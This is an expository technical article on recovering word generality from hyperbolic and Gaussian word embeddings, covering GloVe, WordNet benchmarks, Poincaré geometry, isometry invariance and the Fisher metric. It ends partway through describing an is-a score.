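# Reading generality from the geometry of learned embeddings

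## Word embeddings, generality and hyperbolic space

A word embedding is a learned assignment of a point in some space to every word of a vocabulary. Language programs use the distances between these points, and a good embedding puts words of related meaning close together, so that *cat* is near *dog* and both are far from *parliament*. Words also differ in breadth, as *animal* is broader than *dog* and *dog* is broader than *spaniel*. To answer "which mammal has a strong bite?", a program needs the information that a jaguar is a kind of mammal, not merely that the two words are related. Distance alone cannot show which of two words is broader, because the distance from *dog* to *animal* is the same as the distance from *animal* to *dog*. That requires a coordinate, a single number per word that runs from general to specific. Researchers have looked for such a coordinate in ordinary flat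 space and in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that has much more room for trees than flat space does.

### Learning an embedding from counts

Word embeddings start from a table of counts. A program slides a window along a large text and records $X_{ik}$, the number of times word $k$ appears in the window around word $i$. In *Poincaré GloVe*, Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea (2018) used an English Wikipedia dump of 1.4 billion running words and a window size of ten. After they dropped words with fewer than a hundred occurrences, their table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, with about 700 million non-zero cells, or roughly one in fifty. An embedding compresses this table into about a hundred numbers per word.

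GloVe, an algorithm that Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in 2014, does the compression with one equation. Each word gets two vectors, $w_i$ for its role at the centre of a window and $\tilde w_k$ for its role as context. The starting idea is that their inner product should equal the logarithm of a probability: the share $P_{ik} = X_{ik}/X_i$ of all the context around word $i$ that consists of word $k$, where $X_i$ is the total of row $i$. But $X_{ik}$ stays the same when $i$ and $k$ change places, and $P_{ik}$ does not. So Pennington and colleagues gave every word an adjustable constant, its bias, which soaks up the lopsided term $\log X_i$:

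$$w_i^{\top}\tilde w_k + b_i + \tilde b_k = \log X_{ik}$$

Suppose *dog* occurs a thousand times near *bark* and ten times near *violin*. The right-hand sides are 6.9 and 2.3, so, ignoring the biases, the vector for *dog* should have a larger dot product with the vector for *bark* than with the one for *violin*. No choice of vectors fits 700 million such equations exactly, so training minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights $f(X_{ik}) = \min\{1, (X_{ik}/100)^{3/4}\}$. A pair with ten co-occurrences gets a weight of 0.18, every pair with a hundred or more gets 1, and pairs that never co-occur are left out.

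Nothing in the equation refers to generality. If the finished vectors carry any information about it, that information came in through the counts.

### What counts as general

The is-a relation links a word such as *dog*, the hyponym, to a more general word such as *animal*, its hypernym. The standard reference for these relations in English is WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and links the sets. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) defines x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation runs in only one direction, and it is transitive, so a maple, which is a tree, is also a plant. Because a meaning normally has a single hypernym directly above it, the nouns form something close to a tree, with *entity*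 at the root.

A word's level in WordNet is its number of steps below that root, and researchers commonly use it as a measure of generality, with small numbers for broad words. The measure is rough because the lexicographers went into more detail in some fields than in others, above all in biology, where they included expert terms alongside everyday ones. *Dog* is seven steps below *animal* (by way of canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate), while *plimsoll* is only two below *footwear*, though few people would consider dogs the more specialised idea. WordNet also assigns levels to meanings rather than spellings, so *board* as a piece of lumber and *board* as a committee have separate places in the hierarchy, whereas an ordinary word embedding represents both with one point.

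Two collections of word pairs serve as tests. For the first, *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked more than 600 native English speakers "Is X a type of Y?" and had them answer with a slider. At least ten people rated each of the 2,616 pairs, and their ratings were averaged and converted to a scale from 0 to 10. *Motorcycle/vehicle* scores 9.85, *vehicle/motorcycle* 1.09 and *ear/head* 0. A system being tested also scores every pair, and its result is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With this many pairs, random scores will usually give a correlation within 0.04 of 0. A single rater's correlation with the average of the others is 0.86, which Vulić and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling.

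HyperLex ratings reflect relatedness as well as generality, though. Pairs one step apart in WordNet average 7.86 in the right order and 4.75 in the wrong one, whereas unrelated pairs, like *chimney/swan*, average 0.85. A score that only subtracts one word's generality from the other's will rank the reversed pairs below the unrelated ones, but the raters placed them above. Even a perfect generality coordinate, used alone, would therefore fall short of the ceiling.

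In the second test, WBLESS, a system must decide whether the second noun in a pair is a hypernym of the first, as in *cat/animal*. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, built it from the hypernyms of 200 concrete nouns. The negatives are reversed pairs, pairs that share a hypernym (*cat/monkey*), parts with their wholes, and nouns matched at random. Weeds and colleagues made the two classes equal in size so that guessing, or always giving the same answer, yields 50% accuracy. Their original set had 1,976 pairs. Later work mostly uses a smaller version, for which *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (2023) lists 834 positives and 834 negatives. Most systems produce a score, so they need a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. Nguyen, Köper and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and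 Directionality*, learned the cut-off from a random 2% of the pairs (about 33), tested on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over a thousand repetitions. Others have copied this procedure.

*Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) provides baselines besides chance for both tests, though only for the nouns in HyperLex. It tested plain cosine similarity, which is the same whichever word comes first, and counts of Hearst patterns, which are phrases like "animals such as cats" that show which word is more general.

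| Scoring method | HyperLex (rank correlation) | WBLESS (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Hearst patterns, best variant on each test | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| One human rater against the rest | 0.86 | no figure |

So similarity alone gets a system only slightly above chance. The phrase counts do far better, but they come from text in which writers more or less state the is-a relation outright, an advantage that an embedding trained only on co-occurrence lacks.

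### Why trees suit hyperbolic space

The number of nodes at each level of a regular tree grows exponentially with depth. A tree with branching factor $b$ has $(b+1)b^{\ell-1}$ nodes at level $\ell$. When $b = 2$, the root has three neighbours and every other node has two children, so the tree has 3 nodes at level 1, 48 at level 5 and 1,536 at level 10.

If we draw the tree in the flat plane, with the root in the middle and level $\ell$ on a circle of radius $\ell$, the circle at level 10 is 62.8 units long, which leaves 0.04 units per node. At level 20, 1.57 million nodes lie on a circle of length 126, so neighbours are less than 0.0001 apart, although each is still at least one unit from its parent. Nodes from separate branches end up thousands of times closer to each other than to their ancestors.

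In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius $r$ has length $2\pi\sinh r$ and encloses an area of $2\pi(\cosh r - 1)$. Both $\sinh r$ and $\cosh r$ are close to $e^r/2$ when $r$ is large, so the length and area grow exponentially too. At radius 10 the circle is about 69,200 units long, which leaves about 45 units for each of the 1,536 nodes. Each further unit of radius multiplies the length by about 2.7 but only doubles the number of nodes, so there is always room for the next level. Trees also fit in higher-dimensional hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with radius.

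In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, Nickel and Kiela (2017) embedded WordNet's 82,115 nouns in hyperbolic and flat space, training the embeddings to place each noun near its hypernyms. They then ranked each true hypernym by its distance from the word, against the nouns with no such relation to it. The mean rank was 4.9 in five hyperbolic dimensions and 3,542 in five flat dimensions. With two hundred flat dimensions it was still 1,157.

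But Nickel and Kiela trained on the hierarchy itself. The evidence that counts from ordinary text have a tree-like shape is weaker. Țifrea and colleagues converted their counts into distances and measured how far these depart from distances in a tree. The measure takes four words, splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and adds the distances within the two pairs for each split. Half the gap between the two largest sums is zero in any tree. The average they found was 0.088, against a mean distance of 4.35, which looks very tree-like. But the result depended heavily on how they converted counts into distances. With other conversions, twice the average departure, as a fraction of the mean distance, ranged from 0.90 down to 0.003. The measure is also zero when all words are equally far apart, as in a tree with a central hub and equal spokes, which has no meaningful hierarchy.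 The low figures make hyperbolic space reasonable to try for word embeddings, but they don't establish that words need it.

### The disc, the ball and the half-plane

Nobody can draw the hyperbolic plane on flat paper without distortion, so mathematicians use several maps of it, much as geographers do with the globe. The Poincaré disc is the inside of a circle of radius 1. The distance between points $x$ and $y$ in it is

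$$d(x,y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary length on the page and arcosh is the inverse of cosh. With the inside of a sphere in place of the disc, in any number of dimensions, the same formula gives the Poincaré ball.

As an example, take the centre and a point halfway to the edge. The fraction is $2 \times 0.25 / 0.75 = 2/3$, so the distance is $\operatorname{arcosh}(5/3) = \ln(5/3 + 4/3) = \ln 3$, about 1.10. More generally, a point at length $r$ on the page lies $\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ from the centre, which is 2.94 for $r = 0.9$ and 5.29 for $r = 0.99$. The denominators shrink towards zero near the edge, so distances there grow without limit and the edge is infinitely far away. A point on the edge is called an ideal point. No word lies there, but an ideal point can serve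 as a direction. *HoroPCA* (Chami, Gu and colleagues, 2021) uses ideal points in hyperbolic space where one would use unit vectors in flat space.

The half-plane is another map of the same hyperbolic plane. It consists of the points $(x, y)$ with $y$ above zero, and its distance is

$$d\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2)\big) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2}{2\,y_1y_2}\right)$$

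From (0, 1) to (0, 3) the fraction is $4/6$, so the distance is again $\ln 3$. The two distances match because the disc can be mapped onto the half-plane without changing any distance, so that the centre goes to (0, 1) and the point halfway up the vertical radius goes to (0, 3). The distance between two points on the same vertical line is the difference between the logarithms of their $y$ values. The natural vertical coordinate is therefore $\ln y$, called height from here on.

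Two dimensions are too few for a real vocabulary, so in some of their models Țifrea and colleagues gave every word a position in each of fifty separate discs, a hundred numbers in all. The squared distance between two words is the sum of their squared distances in the fifty discs.

### Moving everything without changing a distance

An isometry is a map of a space onto itself that preserves every distance. In the flat plane, the isometries are translations, rotations, reflections and their combinations. In flat spaces of any dimension, every isometry has the form $x \mapsto Qx + t$, where the matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects and the vector $t$ shifts.

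Rotations about the centre of the Poincaré disc, and reflections in a line through the centre, are isometries there as well, because they alter none of the lengths in the distance formula. An ordinary shift is not, as it would push some points over the edge. Its place is taken by the Möbius translation, which rests on an operation called Möbius addition:

$$x \oplus y = \frac{(1 + 2\langle x,y\rangle + \lVert y\rVert^2)\,x + (1-\lVert x\rVert^2)\,y}{1 + 2\langle x,y\rangle + \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

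with $\langle x,y\rangle$ for the inner product. To bring a chosen point $m$ to the centre, replace every point $y$ by $(-m) \oplus y$. For points along one diameter this reduces to $(y-m)/(1-my)$. With $m = 0.5$, the point 0.5 goes to 0, the old centre goes to −0.5, and 0.9 goes to 0.727. The distance between the points at 0.5 and 0.9 was $\ln 19 - \ln 3$, or 1.85, and it is still 1.85 afterwards. Every isometry of the disc is a Möbius translation followed by a rotation or a reflection (either of which may do nothing), and the ball works the same way.

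If *animal* is at the centre of the disc, *dog* at 0.5 and *spaniel* at 0.9, their radii, or hyperbolic distances from the origin, are 0, 1.10 and 2.94, so radius increases with specificity. After the translation above, *dog* has radius 0, *animal* 1.10 and *spaniel* 1.85. Reading radius as specificity would now make *dog* the most general word, though the distances between the words have not changed. Training that depends only on distances gives no reason to prefer either placement. This raises the question of which choice of origin and axes, or frame, makes a coordinate measure generality, and what information beyond the distances is needed to find it. Țifrea and colleagues proposed an answer for hyperbolic word embeddings. They used sets of presumably general and presumably specific words to choose the frame, then read generality from height, which they tied to the spread of a Gaussian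 distribution. The question is just as open for ordinary word vectors, which lie in flat space, where shifts and rotations also preserve distances.

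## Why training does not fix position or direction

Țifrea and colleagues had to change GloVe before they could train it in hyperbolic space. GloVe compares two words by their inner product, and hyperbolic space has no clear counterpart of an inner product. It does have distances, though, and in flat space a simple identity links the two:

$$-\tfrac12\lVert w_i-\tilde w_k\rVert^2 \;=\; w_i^{\top}\tilde w_k-\tfrac12\lVert w_i\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert \tilde w_k\rVert^2$$

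Each of the last two terms depends on one word only, so the biases can absorb them. GloVe with a squared distance can therefore fit exactly the same counts as GloVe with an inner product. Once the equation contains a distance, the hyperbolic one can take its place, which gives the loss

$$J=\sum_{i,k} f(X_{ik})\Big(-h\big(d(w_i,\tilde w_k)\big)+b_i+\tilde b_k-\log X_{ik}\Big)^2$$

The $w_i$ and $\tilde w_k$ are now points in a ball or in a set of discs, $d$ is the hyperbolic distance, and $h$ is an increasing function that the experimenter picks. For given biases, words that often co-occur need a small $h(d)$, so training pulls them together. Țifrea and colleagues mainly used $h(x)=x^2$ and $h(x)=\cosh^2 x$. The choice affects the scale of the embedding. $x^2$ reaches 9 at a distance of 3, while $\cosh^2 x$ reaches it at about 1.76, so words trained with $\cosh^2 x$ lie much closer together.

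Now take any isometry $\varphi$, apply it to every word point and every context point, and leave the biases alone:

$$d\big(\varphi(w_i),\varphi(\tilde w_k)\big)=d(w_i,\tilde w_k)\quad\text{for all } i,k,$$
$$\text{so}\quad J\big(\varphi(w),\varphi(\tilde w),b,\tilde b\big)=J(w,\tilde w,b,\tilde b).$$

The loss depends on the points only through the distances $d$, so it stays the same if the word and context points all move together in a way that preserves those distances. Moving the words alone would change almost every distance in the sum, so the loss does constrain where the words sit relative to the context points. In a single disc, training leaves two numbers free for the position of the whole cloud and one for its direction, and the cloud can also be mirrored.

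Ordinary GloVe has this freedom too. Adding a vector $t$ to every word vector changes the inner product with context word $k$ by $t^{\top}\tilde w_k$, whichever word is at the centre of the window, and the bias $\tilde b_k$ can cancel that. Rotating all the word and context vectors together changes no inner product at all. (Language models allow larger changes still.)

### Three words on a line

If *animal* is at the centre of the disc, *dog* at 0.5 and *cat* at −0.5, a Möbius translation of the disc can move *dog* to the centre.

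| Word | Position before | Radius before | Position after | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.10 |
| *dog* | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| *cat* | −0.5 | 1.10 | −0.8 | 2.20 |

The distance from *animal* to each of the other words is 1.10 in both placements, and the distance from *dog* to *cat* is 2.20 in both. A loss that depends only on distances therefore has the same value for both placements, even though *animal* has the smallest radius in one and *dog* has the smallest in the other. The same can happen with any word in the vocabulary, because every point of hyperbolic space has a reflection that takes it to the origin, as *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2018) notes.

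*Animal* is halfway between the other two words in both placements, so its middle position is a fact about the embedding, but that doesn't show that it is the most general of the three. If *animal*, *dog* and *spaniel* were evenly spaced along a line in that order, the three distances would be the same as before, but the middle word would be *dog*, which is less general than *animal*.

Trees in general have this ambiguity, because the distances between nodes are the same whichever node we call the root. In the regular tree with branching factor 2, every node that has children has three neighbours, whether or not it is the root. We can identify the root only from where the branches end, and in WordNet they end at uneven depths. Distances can show which words are central, but concluding that these are the general words requires a further assumption.

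### Which readings survive

Rotating the embedding about the centre changes its direction, and a Möbius translation changes its position. Some readings stay the same under both, some only under rotation, and some under neither.

| Reading | After a rotation about the centre | After a Möbius translation |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and nearest neighbours | same | same |
| Tree-likeness | same | same |
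| Angle at one word between the paths to two others | same | same |
| Norm (length on the page) and radius | same | different |
| Angle at the origin, cosine similarity | same | different |
| A single coordinate, or height in the half-plane | different | different |

Tree-likeness is safe because its definition uses only sums of distances among four words. Distance from a named word such as *entity* is also safe, because *entity* moves with the other words. The unsafe readings all measure from something that stays fixed when the words move.

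Angles measured at the origin stay the same when an embedding is converted between the two common maps of hyperbolic space, the Poincaré ball and the Lorentz model, but they can change when the items are translated. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares items by the "root angle", the angle between the shortest paths from the origin to each item, and shows that it is the same in both maps. The conversion takes one map's origin to the other's, so the items keep their place relative to it. A translation can move them to different sides of the origin. For example, *dog* at 0.5 and *cat* at −0.5 are 180° apart as seen from the origin, and their cosine similarity is −1. A translation that brings the point −0.9 to the origin puts *cat* at 0.73, *animal* at 0.9 and *dog* at 0.97. All three are now on the same side, so the angle between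 *dog* and *cat* is 0° and their cosine similarity is 1.

This dependence shows up in the analogy results of Țifrea and colleagues. An analogy question asks for the word that is to *woman* as *king* is to *man*. Their method computes a point where the answer should lie and picks the nearest word, either by hyperbolic distance or by cosine similarity. In an embedding of fifty discs with $h(x)=x^2$, distance gave 61.6% correct answers and cosine 46.4%. But in one of their hundred-dimensional balls, with $h(x)=\cosh^2 x$, cosine did slightly better, at 63.4% against 60.7%. That would be surprising if the ball's origin lay at a random place among the words.

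### A score that uses the norm

Nickel and Kiela read generality directly from the norm. They argued that a root at the centre is fairly close to everything, while leaves can spread out near the edge, and that the hierarchy is "solely determined by the distance of points to the origin". To rate how far $u$ is a kind of $v$, they used

$$\text{score}(u \text{ is-a } v) = -\big(1+\alpha(\lVert v\rVert-\lVert u\rVert)\big)\,d(u,v),\qquad \alpha=1000$$

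A higher score means a stronger is-a relation. The distance lowers the score of unrelated pairs, and the bracket is meant to add a penalty when the supposed hypernym $v$ lies further out than $u$. (With so large an $\alpha$, the bracket turns negative once $v$ is nearer the centre by more than 0.001, and from then on a greater distance raises the score.)

In the first placement above, "dog is-a animal" scores $499 \times 1.10$, or about 548, and "animal is-a dog" scores about −550. After the translation, the two scores swap. Nickel and Kiela's training cannot rule this out, because their loss also contains only distances. The loss is low when a noun is closer to its hypernym than to ten randomly drawn nouns that are not its hypernyms. They also dropped the direction of each is-a link before training, so the training pairs do not show which noun is broader.

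Țifrea and colleagues objected to the score on these grounds, arguing that one must find and fix an isometry before using any quantity that depends on the frame. Suzuki, Takahama and Onoda (2019), in *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, went further and held that the initial vectors alone determine which node ends up nearest the origin. They therefore separated generality from position by giving each item a point $x$ and a separate number $r$. Item 1 is above item 2 if the distance between their points is at most $r_1-r_2$. Translating all the points or adding a constant to every $r$ leaves these relations unchanged. (Entailment cones, a related method, do assume a centre.) But this kind of training needs pairs whose order is known, which a table of co-occurrence counts does not provide.

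Still, the norm was useful for measuring generality. On the nouns of HyperLex, Nickel and Kiela's score had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the human ratings, compared with 0.389 for their flat embedding, and its accuracy on WBLESS was 0.86. They did not choose a frame after training. A randomly placed origin is very unlikely to have produced those figures, so something must have put the general nouns near the centre.

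### What puts the origin among the general words

Where the nouns end up depends largely on where they start. Nickel and Kiela drew every coordinate at random between −0.001 and 0.001, so all nouns began almost exactly at the centre. They also trained at a tenth of the normal learning rate for the first ten passes through the data, which let the nouns separate by direction before they moved far out. The training pairs linked each noun to all its hypernyms, at every level, so *entity* was linked to the whole vocabulary. It ended up in the middle because it had to stay close to every other noun.

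Training also tends to leave the middle of the cloud of points near the origin. In flat space, plain gradient descent on a loss built on distances never moves the mean of the points, because the two points in each pair are moved by equal and opposite amounts. Hyperbolic space has no such exact rule, but a cloud that starts at the origin and spreads in all directions will tend to stay centred there.

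Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Rotated Hyperbolic Wrapped Normal Distribution for Hierarchical Representation Learning*, point out that the root of a tree can go anywhere in hyperbolic space without changing any distances. To test how much the initial vectors matter, they trained embeddings on part of WordNet from two kinds, one with all coordinates within 0.001 of zero and the other with all coordinates within 0.001 of one. Mean rank means the same as in Nickel and Kiela's experiment, and lower is better.

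| Dimensions | Mean rank, start near 0 | Mean rank, start near 1 | Norm of root, start near 0 | Norm of root, start near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.03 | 0.122 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 3.27 | 3.21 | 0.042 | 0.650 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 2.86 | 0.031 | 0.732 |
| 20 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.024 | 0.801 |

The embeddings are about equally good, but in twenty dimensions the root's radius is 2.20 after the unusual start, compared with 0.05 after the usual one. That is as far out as *cat* in the second placement above. Cho and colleagues give the norm of the root only, so the table doesn't show how badly a norm-based score would do after the unusual start. I think the result supports both sides of the argument. The root's position is quite predictable (in twenty dimensions its norm varied by only about 0.001 to 0.004 between runs), but it is predictable because of the choice of starting values.

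In some models, the loss itself keeps the cloud at the origin. *A Wrapped Normal Distribution on Hyperbolic Space for Gradient-Based Learning* (Nagano, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hyperbolic autoencoder in which one network turns each input into a small bell-shaped distribution over hyperbolic space, and a second network rebuilds the input from a point drawn from that distribution. The loss includes a penalty for straying from a prior, a fixed distribution centred on the origin. Translating the whole embedding away from the origin raises this penalty, so the loss no longer has translation symmetry. The effect doesn't require curved space. When Cho and colleagues trained such autoencoders on a binary tree of depth four, the correlation between a node's norm and its depth was 0.93 in their own hyperbolic version and 0.76 in a flat one.

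Other methods add a training term that controls where points lie relative to the origin. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) fits the distances in a known hierarchy and also requires all nodes at the same level to have the same norm, so it works only when the levels are known beforehand. *HRCF* (2022), a method for recommender systems, doesn't need levels. It treats the centre of the embedding as the root, moves it to the origin and pushes the other points outwards. This assumes that the central point is the most general, which is unsafe because the centre of the chain *animal*, *dog*, *spaniel* is *dog*, not *animal*.

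Rounding can also single out the origin, because software can't place points arbitrarily close to the edge of the ball. Nickel and Kiela moved any point that landed outside the ball back inside, to about 0.00001 from the edge, which is a hyperbolic distance of 12.2 from the centre. In *Structural Hierarchy and Geometry in Molecular Representation Learning* (2026), an embedding of molecules ran into a similar limit. Practically every point ended up at the same radius, and distance ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine similarity did. The radius held no information until a bounded version of the model kept the points away from the limit.

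In practice, the origin's position is seldom random. *A Unified Framework of Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2026) tested a range of methods on a tree in two dimensions, and most of them placed nodes higher in the tree at smaller radii and leaves at larger ones. For data that form a tree, with ordinary starting values, the raw radius is a reasonable first guess at generality. The radius is harder to interpret for embeddings learned from co-occurrence counts, because words near the origin may be there for some other reason, such as word frequency, which also correlates with the norm.

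None of this fixes the direction, however. The tiny initial vectors are spread about evenly in every direction, and rotating the embedding about the origin doesn't affect a round prior, a rule about norms or a limit on the radius. So none of these helps us read height, which requires knowing which direction is up.

### A separate choice for each disc

The embeddings that Țifrea and colleagues used for generality consist of fifty discs, and there the freedom is greater than that of a single disc. Write $x_j$ for the position of a word in disc $j$, and apply a different isometry $\varphi_j$ in each disc:

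$$\sum_{j=1}^{50} d\big(\varphi_j(x_j),\varphi_j(y_j)\big)^2=\sum_{j=1}^{50} d(x_j,y_j)^2$$

One can turn the seventh disc upside down and shift the twelfth without touching the others. Every term in the total distance stays the same, so the loss does too. Each disc needs two numbers for its centre and one for its direction, which makes 150 for all fifty discs. A single hundred-dimensional ball would need more, 100 for the centre and 99 for a direction. But each disc needs a separate decision, because a frame that is right in one disc gives no information about the next.

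When heights are added across discs, a disc facing the wrong way can cancel one facing the right way. Suppose *dog* is at the centre of two discs and *animal* is halfway up the vertical radius of each. *Animal* has height 1.10 in each disc, so its total is 2.20 and *dog*'s is 0, which correctly ranks *animal* as more general. If the second disc is turned upside down, the height of *animal* there becomes −1.10, its total falls to 0, and the two words appear equally general, although the distance between them is still 1.55. With fifty discs facing up or down at random, most of the differences in height would cancel like this, even if every disc ordered the words perfectly along its own axis. Țifrea and colleagues therefore choose a centre and a direction in each disc separately before adding the heights.

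## Reading generality as the spread of a Gaussian

We need to know what the vertical coordinate is supposed to measure before we can choose a centre and a direction in each disc. Țifrea and colleagues took their answer from an older kind of embedding, in which each word is a bell curve instead of a point, and a wider curve means a more general word. A classical result in statistics connects the two kinds of embedding, because bell curves, with the natural distance between them, form a hyperbolic half-plane whose vertical coordinate is the width of the curve.

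### Words as bell curves

*Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) represents each word as a Gaussian (normal) distribution over the embedding space. The mean $\mu$ is the word's location, like an ordinary word vector, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is how far the word spreads around it. In fifty dimensions, each word has either a separate standard deviation for every coordinate (a diagonal Gaussian) or a single one for all of them (a spherical Gaussian).

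Training sets the widths as well as the means. To measure how well a word $i$ fits a context word $k$, Vilnis and McCallum took the logarithm of the overlap between their Gaussians, which in one dimension is

$$\ln\int p_i(x)\,p_k(x)\,dx=-\tfrac12\ln s-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_k)^2}{2s}+\text{constant},\qquad s=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_k^2$$

Training raises this quantity for words that occur together until it exceeds the value for randomly matched words by a set margin. If two means are a distance $D$ apart, the overlap is largest when $s=D^2$. A word whose contexts are all nearby therefore fits them best with a narrow Gaussian, while a word whose contexts are scattered across the space needs a wide one. *Animal* appears in more varied contexts than *spaniel*, so its Gaussian should end up wider.

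In the results on three billion words of text, width seems to roughly match generality. Among the neighbours of *feeling*, the widest are *sense*, *mind* and *mood*, and the narrowest are *diffidence* and *joviality*. Word frequency doesn't fully explain this, since *sadness* and *sincerity* are narrower than their frequency would predict. But width reflects how varied a word's contexts are, and generality is only one reason for variety. *Coldness* is rare but has a wide Gaussian because it has several meanings. *Such* is also very wide, though it doesn't really name a general concept.

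Some general words are also rarely used in contexts where they would be correct. Vilnis and McCallum point out that people write "look at that dog" but rarely "look at that mammal". *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) makes the same point about "I have a cat", and concludes that Gaussians trained on raw text will fail to enclose some hyponyms in their true hypernyms.

### From bell curves to the half-plane

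To compare this with a hyperbolic embedding, we need a distance between Gaussians. The ordinary distance between the pairs $(\mu,\sigma)$ is a poor choice. Gaussians with means 0 and 1 hardly overlap if both have a standard deviation of 0.1, but they are almost identical if both have a standard deviation of 10.

The Fisher metric instead measures how quickly a distribution changes as its parameters change. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, prefer it mainly because it is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when a sufficient statistic replaces the data. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameters.

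To calculate it, take the derivative of the log density with respect to each parameter, multiply the derivatives in pairs, and average over the distribution. With $u=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, the log density of a one-dimensional Gaussian is $-\ln\sigma-u^2/2$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial\mu}=\frac{u}{\sigma},\qquad \frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{u^2-1}{\sigma}$$

The variable $u$ has a standard normal distribution, so $u^2$ averages 1, $u^4$ averages 3, and odd powers average 0. The square of the first derivative therefore averages $1/\sigma^2$. The square of the second averages $(3-2+1)/\sigma^2=2/\sigma^2$, and the product of the two averages 0. The length $ds$ of a small step is then given by

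$$ds^2=\frac{d\mu^2+2\,d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A small step in the half-plane has $ds^2=(dx^2+dy^2)/y^2$, which differs only by the 2. Setting $x=\mu/\sqrt2$ and $y=\sigma$ turns $d\mu^2$ into $2\,dx^2$, and the Fisher metric becomes $2(dx^2+dy^2)/y^2$. So, as Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2012), in *Fisher information distance*, show,

$$d_F\big((\mu_1,\sigma_1),(\mu_2,\sigma_2)\big)=\sqrt2\;d\Big(\big(\tfrac{\mu_1}{\sqrt2},\sigma_1\big),\big(\tfrac{\mu_2}{\sqrt2},\sigma_2\big)\Big)$$

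where $d$ is the half-plane distance. The factor in front changes only the scale. For means of 0 and 1, the Fisher distance is 5.59 when both standard deviations are 0.1, and 0.10 when both are 10. For Gaussians with the same mean, it is $\sqrt2\,|\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)|$, so doubling the width always covers a distance of 0.98, however wide the Gaussian was to begin with. Height in the half-plane, $\ln y$, is now the logarithm of a standard deviation.

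The shortest path between two narrow Gaussians goes through wider ones. *Poisson-Sampled Fréchet Means on Gaussian Information Manifolds* (2025) treats the case of equal widths. If the means are −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the halfway point has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. This path is 7.5 units long, compared with 20 for a path that keeps the standard deviation at 0.1. Similarly, the route from *dog* to *cat* in a tree goes up through a broader word and down again.

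However, none of this determines which Gaussian a trained point represents, because isometries leave the loss of Țifrea and colleagues unchanged. One isometry of the half-plane moves every point $(x,y)$ to $(x,y)/(x^2+y^2)$. It takes (0, 3) to (0, 1/3), so a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 becomes one with a standard deviation of 1/3. The same move would change the loss in Vilnis and McCallum's model, which contains the widths themselves. The Gaussian picture gives a reason to read height in a hyperbolic embedding as generality, but only in a frame where height behaves like a width.

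### Diagonal and spherical Gaussians

The coordinates of a diagonal Gaussian are independent, so its log density is a sum with one term per coordinate. Products of derivatives from different coordinates average to zero, and the squared distances add up:

$$d_F^2=2\sum_{j=1}^{n} d\Big(\big(\tfrac{\mu_j}{\sqrt2},\sigma_j\big),\big(\tfrac{\mu'_j}{\sqrt2},\sigma'_j\big)\Big)^2$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the rule Țifrea and colleagues used for distances in fifty discs. Each word in their embedding therefore corresponds to a Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation in each of fifty dimensions. *Hyperbolic VAE via Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2022) builds an autoencoder on the same correspondence.

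A spherical Gaussian in $k$ dimensions has $k$ means but only one standard deviation. All $k$ coordinates contribute to the derivative with respect to $\sigma$, which is now a sum of $k$ independent terms, and its square averages $2k/\sigma^2$. The metric is

$$ds^2=\frac{d\mu_1^2+\dots+d\mu_k^2+2k\,d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Dividing the means by $\sqrt{2k}$ turns the Fisher metric on spherical Gaussians in $k$ dimensions into $2k$ times the metric of a single hyperbolic half-space with $k+1$ dimensions. A hundred-dimensional hyperbolic ball thus corresponds to spherical Gaussians in 99 dimensions, where each word's Gaussian has the same width in every direction.

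With fifty discs, a word has fifty widths and can be wide in some discs and narrow in others. Țifrea and colleagues plotted some of the half-planes from a smaller model with ten discs and found different hierarchies in different half-planes. The correspondence doesn't extend to Gaussians with arbitrary covariance matrices, whose geometry is not hyperbolic. Even in two dimensions, Costa and colleagues could not derive a general formula for the Fisher distance between two such Gaussians.

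### The is-a score

Once every disc has a frame, Țifrea and colleagues convert each word to its Gaussian and score the statement "$v$ is a $w$" as

$$\text{is-a}(v,w)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ln\sigma_j(w)-\ln\sigma_j(v)\big)$$

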